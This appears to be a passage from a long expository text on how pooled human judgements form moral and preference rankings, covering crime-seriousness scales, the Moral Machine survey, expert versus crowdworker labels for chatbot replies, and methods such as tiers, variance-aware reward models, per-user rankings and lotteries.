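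Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaging on 3,000 dilemmas by comparing the averaged model's choice with the Borda winner among voters sampled from the individual models. The two matched 98.2 per cent of the time with two outcomes and 95.1 per cent with ten, so conflicts between camps seem to have rarely changed the winner. But the test compared the averaged model only with other models, and each person gave only about 14 answers, too few to pin down 23 weights. In a simulation with just ten features, the method identified the group's choice 84.3 per cent of the time with 30 answers per person and 92.4 per cent with 100.

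One objection is that a view doesn't become right because most people hold it. If most visitors to the website would spare a doctor before a homeless person, the system will learn the same preference, because averaging their answers doesn't remove a prejudice that most of them share.

Noothigattu and colleagues reply that philosophers have debated ethical principles for centuries without agreeing on a specification that a machine could follow, and the car must still act. They would use the vote only when no technical measure can avoid the dilemma and no relevant law settles it. They also want to add ethical principles over time and use society's choice when those principles don't settle a case. They admit that it is contentious whether features such as gender and profession should count at all.

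This is a reasonable defence of the system as a compromise, since a decision procedure can be acceptable without always being right, but it is a weaker defence of the system's moral accuracy. Noothigattu and colleagues quote an argument by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues that merging many people's views could produce a morally better system than any individual, because their "idiosyncratic moral mistakes" would cancel out. This is Condorcet's argument again, and it works only for mistakes that people make independently. A rule that forbids the car to consider gender or profession would deal with a shared prejudice, but it would need a justification other than the vote.

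## Does the ranking change when the raters change?

A merged ranking depends on who the raters are and on the rule that merges their answers. The 266 students who judged Thurstone's offences in the 1920s all attended one university, and other people might have ranked the offences differently. Several researchers have repeated the study, so we can compare the results.

### Seventy years of offences

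For *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited* (2000), Stone gave 260 college students the same 171 pairs and the same definitions in the late 1990s. The top and bottom of the ranking hardly changed. Vagrancy came last in 1927, in a 1966 repeat by the psychologist Clyde Coombs, and in Stone's study. Rape came first in 1927, and homicide came first in both repeats.

The middle of the scale changed more. Bootlegging departed most from the overall trend. Students in the 1990s judged it less serious, which isn't surprising, since Prohibition had ended in 1933. Seduction also fell on the scale, and sex offences in general had already fallen by 1966.

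The correlation between the 1927 scale and the new one was 0.51. Stone calls the similarity remarkable, which seems too strong. If the scale values follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.51 means that about two thirds of pairs of offences keep the same order, compared with half for two unrelated scales. Stone also notes that almost every offence lies within the 95 per cent limits around the trend, but those limits are wide when the correlation is this low.

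Most of the change must come from a shift in opinions about the offences or about what the words meant, because two groups of about 260 people with the same opinions would have produced scales that differed only slightly by chance.

Some other studies found closer agreement, but their lists were easier to rank. In *Scaling the Perception of Crime Severity Using Thurstone's Method of Paired Comparisons*, Trynes (1993) had 78 New Zealand students and soldiers compare ten crimes. Students and soldiers largely agreed on the order, as did men and women. But the list ran from murder to possessing cannabis, and people with very different values can agree that murder is worse. So many votes were unanimous or nearly unanimous that the usual scaling method didn't work.

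*Methodological Aspects of Measuring Preferences Using the Rank and Thurstone Scale* (Dębicka, Mazurek and Ostasiewicz, 2022) reports the vote shares for 219 Polish students who compared ten offences in pairs. In 22 of the 45 pairs, at least 90 per cent of the students chose the same offence as the more serious. In eight pairs the majority was below 70 per cent, and the students split evenly between domestic violence and kidnapping for ransom. A new group of students would probably reproduce most of the order, but nobody could predict which of those two they would rank higher.

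The students also ranked all ten offences at once. Both methods gave the same overall order, but this hides a large discrepancy on one pair. In the pairwise task, 67 per cent judged paedophile acts more serious than violent rape. The published counts for the ranking task show that at most 48 per cent could have put them in that order. Either many students changed their answer between tasks or one of the tables contains an error.

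### Groups agree more than people do

*Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences* (Borg, 1988) examines individual answers as well as averages. Eighty students compared ten offences, and their pooled answers fitted Thurstone's model extremely well and gave a scale similar to the earlier two. But 69 per cent of the averaged data combined distinct subgroups of students, who divided the offences into sets whose seriousness they couldn't compare. Borg concludes that the scale describes a regularity of the population, and it may not match how any one student would order the offences.

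Later research on ratings found the same contrast between groups and individuals. *The perceived seriousness of crimes* (Borg, Hermann and Bilsky, 2022) reports that studies comparing men with women, or one country with another, mostly find similar scales. But in 1991 Rossi and colleagues found a mean correlation of only 0.54 between each person's ratings and the average of everyone's.

Averaging explains how both results can be true. If each person's ratings correlate 0.54 with the average, and people depart from it independently, then two people's ratings correlate about 0.54² = 0.29. The averages of two groups of n people from the same population correlate

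0.29n / (1 + 0.29(n − 1))

For groups of 100, this is 0.98. Two large groups can therefore produce almost the same scale even though two individuals agree rather poorly.

The formula assumes that both groups come from the same population. If one group gives a dimension more weight than the other, recruiting more people won't remove that difference. Age seems to create such a difference. Older people tend to rate all crimes as fairly serious, while younger people are more lenient about petty ones. This spreads younger people's ratings further apart, but it doesn't necessarily change the order of the offences.

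### Countries in the Moral Machine data

The Moral Machine website is better for finding lasting differences between groups because it has enough visitors to average out noise in individual answers. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) asked visitors, "What should the self-driving car do?" Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was random, and the others came in pairs that tested whether answers depended on the characters' sex, age, fitness, social status, species or number. The dilemmas also varied randomly in whether the car had to swerve, whether one group was inside it, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

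Awad and colleagues collected 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones. Since the car always spares one side, visitors spared the young about three times in four.

Almost 493,000 visitors also answered questions about their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences. For example, both men and women favoured sparing women, but women did so more strongly.

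Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues compared the nine preferences in 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each, and a clustering method sorted the countries into three groups:

| Cluster | Examples | How its preferences differed |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Closer to the middle on sparing the young and those of higher status |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan | Weaker preference for the young and for those of higher status |
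| Southern | Latin America, France | Stronger preference for the young, women, the fit and those of higher status, and weaker preference for humans over pets |

These differences are mostly in how strong the preferences are. In nearly all of the 87 countries on one chart, visitors spared the larger group about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, an advantage of roughly 40 to 60 percentage points. The preference for sparing women was weaker and was missing in a few countries.

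The country scores on the project's website run from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the one with the strongest. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists Japan at 0.00 and the United States at 0.68 for sparing the larger group. Japan's preference was therefore the weakest among the ranked countries, but its visitors may still have preferred to spare the larger group.

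Differences in how strongly countries hold the same preferences can still reverse the order of two outcomes, as Ana's and Ben's different weights did for the vaccine plans. Suppose the car can spare either one child or two elderly people, and two countries both prefer to spare the young and to spare more people. The country that gives youth more weight than the extra life puts the child first, while the one that gives it less puts the two elderly people first. The voting system built on these data averages such weights, so its ranking would depend on how many visitors each country supplied.

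The visitors chose to take part, and they aren't representative of their countries' populations. Awad and colleagues describe them as close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy population. Still, visitors from countries culturally further from the United States tended to give answers that differed more from the American ones (correlation 0.49). That would be odd if the differences came only from who visited. A separate survey offers some support. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* found that Japanese respondents gave pedestrians much higher priority than British respondents did, and describes this as consistent with the Moral Machine. That difference may be specific to Japan, though, because the preference for pedestrians was about equally strong in all three Moral Machine clusters.

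A simpler set of dilemmas produced the same order in every country. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, asked 70,000 people whether a man should sacrifice one person to save five from a trolley. Averaged across countries, 81 per cent said he should divert the trolley onto a track where it would kill one worker. This fell to 72 per cent when the worker's body was needed to stop the trolley, and to 51 per cent when the man would have to push someone off a footbridge to stop it. The three percentages came in this order in all 42 countries, although their levels varied widely.

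Participants judged each case separately, so this ranking is based on approval rates, not pairwise labels. The first two cases also have such similar approval rates that a small sample could reverse their order. In an earlier project covering 19 countries, two showed the opposite order for those cases, but they had a median of only 39 people per case and neither difference was statistically significant.

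### Experts and crowdworkers

The choice of raters also matters to AI developers, who can recruit crowdworkers or more expensive experts. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) tested whether this choice changes the results. The raters chose which of two chatbot replies they preferred overall and weren't asked about ethics.

The larger dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons between replies from six AI models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison. The two experts disagreed on 50.1 per cent of them, so a pool's majority label often depends on the tie-breaking rule. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts.

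Even there, the crowdworkers and experts gave different labels 23.6 per cent of the time and picked opposite winners 9.2 per cent of the time. The other differences involved ties. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, the raters were the benchmark's authors and a group of recruited experts. The two groups gave different labels on 30.5 per cent of 246 comparisons and picked opposite winners on 8.5 per cent. Yet in both datasets, the two groups ranked the six models in the same order.

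Ordinary inconsistency among raters could account for the whole 9.2 per cent, so the figure doesn't by itself show that experts and crowdworkers have different standards. Suppose that in each comparison every rater, expert or crowdworker, had an 80 per cent chance of picking the same reply. Two raters from the same pool would both pick it 64 per cent of the time and both reject it 4 per cent of the time. Among comparisons where both pools were unanimous, they would still pick opposite winners 2 × 0.64 × 0.04 / 0.68² = 11 per cent of the time. Real raters disagreed with each other more often than the raters in this example. Comparing two sets of crowdworkers would show how much of the 9.2 per cent comes from expertise.

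Reversed labels can leave a ranking unchanged because they partly cancel out. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons on average. Under the tie rule that Jha used for the full ranking, 29.8 per cent of comparisons changed winner between pools, or about 1,040 per model. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt the model, the net effect would typically be about √1,040 = 32 wins, or 0.9 percentage points of its win rate. The actual shifts had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, about twice as much. So there is probably some consistent difference between experts and crowdworkers, but it is small compared with the number of labels that changed.

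Jha tried five tie rules. The share of opposite winners ranged from 2.5 to 29.8 per cent depending on the rule, but four of the five produced the same ranking. The fifth changed the positions of four of the six models. Jha attributes this to an imbalance in the data, in which raters favoured the second reply 1.78 times as often as the first.

### Why six models are a weak test

Two neighbouring models swap places if a change of pool shifts one relative to the other by more than the gap between them. The standard deviation of this relative shift was 2.6 percentage points, so a gap of 4.3 points leaves a 5 per cent chance of a swap. The more models a ranking contains, the smaller the gaps tend to be. Jha estimated the chance that at least one model would move if models were spread evenly over the same range of win rates. The third column below follows from the gap and a normal curve:

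| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that two given neighbours swap | Chance that at least one model moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 99.97% |

The last column rises quickly because a longer ranking has more neighbouring pairs and smaller gaps. Ten models form nine neighbouring pairs. If each pair independently has an 80 per cent chance of keeping its order, all nine do so only about 13 per cent of the time.

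Jha checked the figure for six models by resampling the real comparisons at random and recomputing both rankings. The rankings differed in 28 per cent of the resamples, which matches the table. However, the real models weren't evenly spaced, so the match gives the table only limited support. The gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha gives the closest pair a 38 per cent chance of swapping, so the chance that any model moves must be at least that high. Applying the table's arithmetic to the real gaps gives about 60 per cent. Resampling probably gives a lower figure because it reuses the same raters' answers, while the table's calculation assumes new shifts.

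The estimates for longer rankings are extrapolations from six models. They assume that the shifts follow a bell curve and that each model shifts independently. The second assumption would fail if, say, experts disliked long answers and several models wrote them. Whatever the exact figures, an unchanged ranking of a few well-separated models is poor evidence that a ranking of 20 would stay the same with different raters.

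It is also poor evidence about single labels. Jha found that the two pools' labels differed on about half of comparisons, whether the models were close in quality (48.1 per cent) or far apart (51.4 per cent). Thousands of comparisons can establish that one model is better on average even when the two replies in any particular pair are close in quality. Offences are different because raters compare the offences themselves, so a wide gap on the scale means that nearly everyone agrees about the pair.

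Developers often use labels one at a time, for example to check whether an *AI judge*, a language model that does the rater's job, agrees with people. Jha tested three such judges. On comparisons where a judge gave the same answer with the replies in either order, it agreed with the crowd majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the expert majority. In the main analysis planned in advance, which covered all comparisons, the gap was 2.2 to 4.3 points, and for two judges it was no longer clearly different from zero. Swapping the order of the replies had a much larger effect, reversing the judges' choices on 24 to 45 per cent of comparisons. The judges may lean towards the crowd because developers trained them on crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha had no training records to test this.

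### Other raters, or other kinds of rater

Studies with more models have also found that rankings can change. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people from 22 demographic groups in the United States and Britain to evaluate 28 models. Their preferences differed most by age, and a model's rank could change substantially from one age group to another. Some of the 28 models would probably change places even between two random halves of the same age group, so only larger changes would be evidence of an age effect. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which concerns marketing ideas, found only small differences in rank among age groups between 25 and 64. The youngest and oldest groups seemed to differ more, but each supplied fewer than 200 evaluations, so the differences could be chance.

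A common check is to drop some raters and see whether the ranking changes. *STABLEVAL* (2026) defines a perfectly stable method as one whose ranking stays the same for every random subset of raters of a given size. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) made a similar check on five experts' aesthetic judgements. Removing one expert gave a pairwise ranking that correlated 0.975 on average with the full panel's, but only about 86 per cent of the top ten stayed in the top ten. The top ranks can therefore change even when the correlation is very high. A single expert's ranking correlated 0.86 with the panel's, partly because the panel included that expert.

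Dropping raters at random shows how much a ranking depends on which members of a pool took part. It can't show how a different pool would rank the options, because any subset of crowdworkers is still made up of crowdworkers. In 1927, a ranking of offences by Thurstone's students could have barely changed when raters were dropped and still placed bootlegging higher than students would in the 1990s.

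### Datasets on moral questions

Several recent datasets keep each rater's answers to moral questions, but their designs don't allow the test that Jha ran on chatbot replies. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) collected 684,360 individual verdicts on 22,451 personal dilemmas from the kind of forum that *Scruples* used. Each verdict is on whether one person's conduct was acceptable, so it is a judgement about a cut-off. For *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), 23 trained annotators marked which moral values, such as respect for authority, tweets expressed, and their agreement was low to moderate. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) had three people from a pool of five judge each item and recorded the principles they cited, but five people are too few to compare groups.

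*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) comes closest to collecting pairwise moral labels. Its three annotators each chose the preferable of two actions in 100 everyday dilemmas. Any two annotators chose the same action in roughly 65 to 69 per cent of cases, so replacing one annotator with another would change about a third of the labels. But each dilemma has its own two actions, so the labels can't be combined into one ranking to test for stability.

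The same annotators agreed almost completely on the narrower question of what would benefit the person described in the dilemma. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement was 0.92 on that question and 0.32 to 0.36 on the choice of action. This suggests that they differed less about what an action would do for that person than about how much that effect should count.

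*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for chatbot replies. Seven people compared pairs of replies overall and on separate qualities, such as which was more specific. On 21 pairs that had divided AI judges, two people agreed on the better reply 57.6 per cent of the time and on the separate qualities 92.8 per cent of the time. The researchers picked those pairs because they were contentious, which lowers the first figure. Agreement also depends on the quality. When two AI judges preferred different replies, they agreed on which was more harmful 91.5 per cent of the time, but on which was more factually accurate only 64.2 per cent of the time. Splitting a judgement into separate qualities therefore doesn't guarantee that new raters will give the same answers, even on a quality that has a factual answer.

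## What can be reported when one full ranking is not supported?

A researcher whose raters disagree can leave some pairs unranked, attach a spread to each score, give different rankings for different people, or combine the raters' reasons instead of their votes.

The right choice depends on why the raters disagree, and Saravanan and colleagues propose a rule to apply to each pair of options. If many raters would choose "can't say", the researcher should ask for more information or make no claim. If few would, but the raters persistently disagree, the researcher should keep separate rankings. Otherwise the disagreement is noise, and the researcher can average it away.

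One-off labels can't guide this choice, because when two explanations predict the same one-off labels, any test that uses only those labels will be wrong at least half the time under one of them. To guarantee the right choice 95 per cent of the time on one pair, Saravanan and colleagues' formulas require about 61,000 ordinary labels, 15,000 repeated ones and 1,000 with a "can't say" option, if the true values lie at least 0.1 from the rule's cut-offs. These figures are for the worst case. In their simulations, 512 ordinary labels and at most 64 of each of the other two kinds were enough.

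### Leaving some pairs unranked

*Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi, Mc Tavish and Ustun, 2025) sorts options into *tiers*. Every option in a higher tier ranks above every option in a lower one. The method does not compare options within a tier, so sharing a tier does not mean they are equal. *Arrovian juntas* also recommends treating two options as uncompared rather than equal whenever a vote can't settle which ranks higher.

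The method needs every rater's answer on every pair, and it allows ties. The researcher also sets a *dissent limit* below one half. No comparison in the result may overrule more than that share of the raters. The method then finds the tiers that compare as many pairs as possible within the limit:

1. For each pair, count how many raters each order would overrule. A rater who reported a tie counts as overruled by either order.
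2. Rule out every order that would overrule too many. If Y can't go above X, draw an arrow from X to Y.
3. Put options in the same tier if the arrows lead from one to the other and back again.
4. Order the tiers by following the remaining arrows.

Take five raters and four acts, as in the paper's own example. All five put A and B above C and D, four put A above B, and three put C above D. Placing A above B would overrule one rater, and placing B above A would overrule four. If the limit is zero, both orders are out, so the arrows run both ways and A and B share a tier. Raising the limit separates more acts:

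| Dissent limit | Raters a comparison may overrule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | A and B, then C and D |
| 20% | One | A, then B, then C and D |
| 40% | Two | A, B, C, D |

Tiers can also hide agreement. Suppose again that 55 per cent of raters rank three acts A, B, C and 45 per cent rank them B, C, A. With a limit below 45 per cent, A has to share a tier with both B and C, so B and C share a tier although every rater puts B above C. This happens at a limit of zero too, even though Kadekodi and colleagues say the result then shows every comparison on which all raters agree. At 45 per cent, the result changes from a single tier to the full majority order.

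A researcher could avoid this by dropping the tiers and listing only the pairs on which enough raters agree. If each rater is consistent and the standard is unanimity, the list is always transitive. With a lower standard, it may contain cycles. Two-thirds majorities can form a cycle among just three options. Each consistent rater disagrees with at least one pair in any cycle, and a cycle among ten options has at most ten pairs, so requiring more than 90 per cent agreement rules cycles out.

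Arrow's theorem does not apply if orderings may leave some pairs of options uncompared. However, *Graph Aggregation* (2016) notes that the theorem applies again if every ordering must have an option that is at least as high as all the others, or one that is at least as low. Leaving other pairs uncompared therefore does little to help a researcher who insists on always naming a best option.

### Tiers on real data

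Kadekodi and colleagues tried the method on five datasets, none of them about ethics. The table shows the results under unanimity and under the highest useful limit below one half:

| Options | Raters | Unanimity: tiers (pairs uncompared) | Highest limit: tiers (pairs uncompared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 law schools | 5 | 4 (40.5%) | 15 (4.2%) |
| 39 seasons of *Survivor* | 6 | 2 (94.9%) | 5 (42.5%) |
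| 7 basketball coaches | 100 | 1 (100%) | 4 (28.6%) |
| 175 computer science departments | 5 | 1 (100%) | 3 (95.5%) |
| 10 kinds of sushi | 5,000 | 1 (100%) | 10 (0%) |

Requiring unanimity is useless with thousands of raters, because a few eccentric answers can merge all the options into one tier. The sushi data support a full ranking, but only if the limit on disagreement with any comparison is raised to 48 per cent, and the ranking's comparisons contradict 42.6 per cent of individual preferences. An ordinary ranking would give the same order without showing this disagreement. In Thurstone's data on crimes, 44 per cent of students judged rape more serious than homicide, so the two would share the top tier at any limit below 44 per cent.

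The researchers also dropped or reversed a tenth of the individual preferences, and no comparison between tiers changed direction in any dataset. Standard methods usually reversed a few per cent of their comparisons, and 45.8 per cent in the worst case. However, a pair that moves into a shared tier doesn't count as reversed, so the tiered method's perfect score is partly because it leaves some pairs unranked.

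Another test used people's judgements of whether 350 chatbot conversations were toxic. The researchers combined five raters' labels into either tiers or Borda scores, trained a model on each, and compared the models' predictions with the labels of 118 other people. The error rate, averaged over toxic and harmless conversations, was 39.9 per cent with tiers and 44.5 per cent with Borda scores. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so neither model predicted individuals well.

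The main drawback is that the method needs a lot of data. It treats a missing answer as a tie, which ensures that later answers can't reverse a comparison, but when data are sparse the options all end up in one tier, as would happen with *Scruples*.

Someone also has to choose the limit on how many people may be overruled. Kadekodi and colleagues suggest that a funder with money for three grants could use the lowest limit that puts exactly three proposals in the top tier. This is practical, but it makes the limit depend on the budget.

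### A score with a spread

A *variance-aware* reward model gives each option a score and a measure of how much opinions of it vary. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses Thurstone's formula, with a mean and a standard deviation for each chatbot reply. The Bradley–Terry model has no standard deviations, so it can only represent a split among raters by moving the two replies' scores closer together.

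Pairwise labels don't determine the size of the spreads. Doubling every mean and spread on Thurstone's scale, or adding ten to every mean, would leave its predictions unchanged.

Thurstone dealt with this by choosing a zero and a unit, and his 171 pairs were then enough to estimate the relative sizes of the spreads. Preference data for AI are often much sparser. If raters compare only two replies to a prompt, two means and two spreads have to be estimated from one vote share. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on pairs alone produced spreads that closely tracked its means, so the spreads added little information.

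Their remedy is to ask two more questions about each reply, called *anchors*: is it above a low bar, and is it above a high bar? This amounts to sorting replies into bad, normal and good. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 10 on the scale, and two replies get these answers:

| | Above the low bar | Above the high bar | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | 84% | 16% | 5 | 5 |
| Second reply | 69% | 31% | 5 | 10 |

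For the first reply, the percentages place the low bar one standard deviation below the mean and the high bar one above it. The bars are ten points apart, so two standard deviations equal ten points and the spread is 5. For the second reply, each bar is half a standard deviation from the mean, so the spread is 10. A direct comparison would split raters evenly and would not show either spread.

Using anchors for "more ethical" would bring back the problem of cut-offs. The model assumes that all raters use the same cut-offs, so if two raters order the acts identically but place their cut-offs differently, it would record a disagreement about the acts.

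The reported gains are also weak evidence about human disagreement. With one training set, versions with anchors chose the better reply 78.4 to 82.1 per cent of the time on a standard test, compared with 73.2 per cent without anchors and 71.7 per cent for Bradley–Terry. On a second test, two of the versions with anchors did slightly worse than Bradley–Terry. The anchors came from other AI models, not from raters, so they may have helped simply by passing on what those models had learned about good replies.

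Pan, Yu and colleagues, in *FGD-Align*, instead train a language model to predict close to 50 per cent on contested pairs, which make up 39 per cent of the MultiPref dataset and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2. But their score for these pairs rewards any prediction near 50 per cent, even if raters split 70/30. Their method also estimates a consensus that can give no weight to a rater far from the others, even though it is meant to preserve minority views.

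### A ranking for each group

If raters fall into groups with different standards, a researcher can publish a ranking for each group. Choosing the groups is difficult, and demographic categories often explain little of the disagreement. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed three datasets in which people judged whether texts were offensive. No single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2 per cent of the variation in labels on the same text. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

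Group rankings can conflict even when these figures are small. Suppose 60 per cent of one group choose A over B and 60 per cent of an equally large group choose B over A. Group membership then explains only 4 per cent of the variation, and people in the same group agree only 4 percentage points more often than people in different groups. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' models, knowing raters' demographics barely improved predictions of single labels but helped more with predicting the average for a group or for all raters, because averaging removes much of the variation between individuals.

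Which rater characteristic is relevant also depends on the subject being judged. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that raters' ethnicity was linked to polarised toxicity labels in all but one of its datasets. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which concerns reclaimed slurs, warns that dividing raters into insiders and outsiders misses disagreement within an identity group.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters whose labels agree, instead of grouping them by demographics. This can reveal divisions that researchers did not anticipate, but a clustering method will also find groups in noise. One study, cited in the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026), found that annotators answered inconsistently about 25 per cent of the time across four tasks. Researchers should therefore check that the groups still differ on pairs not used to form them.

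Each group also needs enough raters. As *Judging with Confidence* (2025) sets out, if a share p of the population would choose A, an estimate from m independent labels has a variance of p(1 − p)/m. Suppose 60 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another choose A. With m raters in each, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.24/m + 0.25/m) = 0.7/√m

Each group needs 196 raters for the ten-point difference to equal two standard errors, and even then about half of studies of this size would miss it. Six groups judging Thurstone's 171 pairs would have to provide about 201,000 labels, more than four times as many as he collected.

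### A ranking for each person

A personal ranking avoids having to choose groups but needs many answers from one person. Even someone who never contradicts themselves would generally have to answer at least 57 yes-or-no questions to rank 19 offences, because 56 answers can't distinguish all the possible orders.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, reduce the number of answers needed from each user by drawing on other people's labels. They first train a network on many users' labels, recording who gave each one. The network gives every chatbot reply several base scores, and each user's own score is a weighted sum of them. For a new user, the system only has to estimate the weights. It asks the user to compare the pairs of replies for which its prediction is most uncertain, and 10 to 20 answers are enough. In a test with real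 users, the personalised replies beat the default replies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 67 per cent of the time. *LoRe* (2025) also learns personal weights on shared scores.

Weighting base scores learned from earlier users can represent a new user only if that person cares about the same things, in whatever proportion. If nobody in the first group cared about keeping promises, there may be no weights that represent someone who does. The weights also don't explain a person's ethics. Different sets of base scores and weights can make exactly the same predictions, so a researcher couldn't conclude from them that someone gives honesty a weight of 0.7.

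### Combining reasons instead of votes

*Are You the A-hole?* (Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues, 2026) combines the reasons people give for their verdicts on the kind of Reddit forum that *Scruples* used. Those verdicts judge behaviour against a cut-off, but a similar method could combine the reasons people give for pairwise labels.

The researchers chose 600 posts that had divided commenters. For each comment, a language model, GPT-5.1, recorded whether the commenter thought that the poster had caused harm, meant to, shown empathy and apologised. It also scored the comment from 1 to 5 on five qualities, which set its weight:

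- On harm and intent, the weight is (justification + deliberation) × lack of bias.
- On empathy and apology, it is (ethical principle + fairness) × lack of bias.

Weights run from 2 to 50, so one excellent comment can count as much as ten with a weight of 5. A solver program then finds the set of four answers that contradicts the least total comment weight. Because the researchers impose no logical links between the four answers, this gives the same result as four separate weighted votes, although they describe it as finding the most consistent account.

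A fixed series of rules turns the answers into a verdict. The poster was in the wrong if the harm was intended, and not in the wrong if there was no harm. If the harm was accidental, nobody was in the wrong if the poster showed empathy or apologised, and everyone was in the wrong if the poster did neither.

Voting on reasons can produce a verdict that few people accept. Suppose three comments have equal weight, and the poster clearly showed empathy:

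| | Was there harm? | Was it intended? | Verdict under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| First commenter | Yes | Yes | Poster in the wrong |
| Second commenter | Yes | No | Nobody in the wrong |
| Third commenter | No | Yes | Poster not in the wrong |
| Majority on each question | Yes | Yes | Poster in the wrong |

The system blames the poster, although two of the three commenters don't. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. A court might also prefer to settle each issue separately, so this isn't necessarily a defect, but the result is not a neutral summary of what people concluded.

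The system's verdict differed from the popular one on 372 of the 600 posts, or 62 per cent. The popular verdict is the label on the highest-scoring comment, as on the forum itself, not the label most comments gave. The researchers also picked posts on which opinion was split, so any two methods would often differ. Most changes went from "not in the wrong" to "in the wrong". Munir and colleagues attribute this to better reasoning, but the rules could also explain it, because all intended harm counts as wrong under them and they have no step for provocation or proportion. Running the same rules with equal weights would show how much the quality scores contribute.

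Human reviewers agreed with the system on 86 per cent of 50 posts. If the popular label was also wrong by the system's standard on 62 per cent of these posts, the reviewers agreed with that label on at most 52 per cent. This is some evidence that the system reflects how people reason better than the top comment does.

The reviewers' agreement with the system is poor evidence that its verdicts are correct. With 50 posts, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74 to 93 per cent. The three reviewers came from a fairly uniform pool, and only one reviewed each post, so nobody measured whether they agreed with each other. They didn't know the popular label or the system's four answers, but it is unclear from the paper whether they saw the system's verdict before giving their own. Since these posts had divided the forum, high agreement may mean that the reviewers and the system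 share an outlook. In a separate check of 400 comments, people accepted GPT-5.1's reading of 81 per cent, so about one in five entered the calculation with some fault.

Better reasons also can't settle every dispute. Ana and Ben disagreed about the vaccine plans only because they gave harm and fairness different weights. In Munir and colleagues' system, the researchers' rules settle disputes like this one.

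### The case for keeping every label

*Perspectivists* think that researchers should preserve variation between raters because it is information. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, point out that "bias" can mean either statistical deviation or prejudice, and that a rater whose answers are far from the average isn't necessarily prejudiced. They may belong to the community that a text is about and understand it better than the other raters, in which case the average is the prejudiced answer. If a researcher keeps only the average, nobody can check whether this happened.

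Fleisig and colleagues recommend publishing individual labels where possible, along with how the researchers recruited and screened the raters. They also suggest checking whether raters are consistent with their own earlier answers, to screen out careless raters without excluding careful dissenters. The *Scruples* screening excluded careful dissenters too.

With this approach, detailed records can expose raters' identities, and repeated requests for minority views can burden the people who hold them. Researchers still have to decide which disagreements to accept. Raters can reasonably label a picture of a painted bird "bird" or "painting", but not "cat", and the limits are harder to set for moral questions. Researchers face this decision even with personal rankings, because a system that adapts to each user may also support that user's false beliefs.

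### When only one action is possible

The most serious difficulty for perspectivists is that an institution often has to choose a single action. In the kidney pair that divided raters most evenly, the lasting differences are about 0.6 on Saravanan and colleagues' scale, far above the cut-off of 0.15 in their simulations. Their rule would recommend separate rankings, but the kidney can go to only one patient. Self-driving cars have the same problem because they can't swerve differently for each pedestrian, whereas a chatbot can adapt its style to each user.

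A hospital can keep all the labels and still follow one policy, but someone has to add a decision rule to the tiers, spreads or separate rankings. Sometimes a new option makes that rule unnecessary. Fleisig and colleagues imagine one annotator who wants a chatbot's reply to be concise and another who wants it to be non-discriminatory, and a reply could be both. Similarly, the clinic could hold a lottery that gives extra tickets to people likely to infect others. When no such option exists, there are at least three ways to decide.

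The clinic could announce a **tie-break** in advance, saying that it will choose the cheaper plan whenever raters don't settle the matter. This is predictable, treats like cases alike, and gives critics a definite rule to challenge. But it can conflict with what raters do agree on. Every rater ranked plan A+, which adds appeals, above plan A, but raters were split between each of these and plan B. Suppose A is the cheapest and A+ the most expensive. If the clinic uses cost only for the split pairs, the result is a cycle: A beats B, B beats A+, and A+ beats A. If it instead places all three plans in one tier and uses cost to choose among them, A comes first, although every rater prefers A+ to A.

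The clinic can avoid both results by first removing any plan that everyone ranks below another. That leaves A+ and B, and the clinic chooses B because it is cheaper. However, without A+ the clinic would have chosen A over B, so adding A+ changed the outcome even though A+ was not chosen. A fixed tie-break also tends to favour the same people repeatedly, and if most pairs are unsettled, most decisions depend on it.

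One alternative to a ranking is a lottery over the options. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that standard methods always select the larger side's favourite, even if that side leads by a single vote. In a *random dictatorship*, each option's chance of selection equals the share of raters who rank it first. In the 55/45 example, A would have a 55 per cent chance, B 45 per cent and C none. Raters can't gain by exaggerating, because a group can't give its favourite a chance larger than the group's share.

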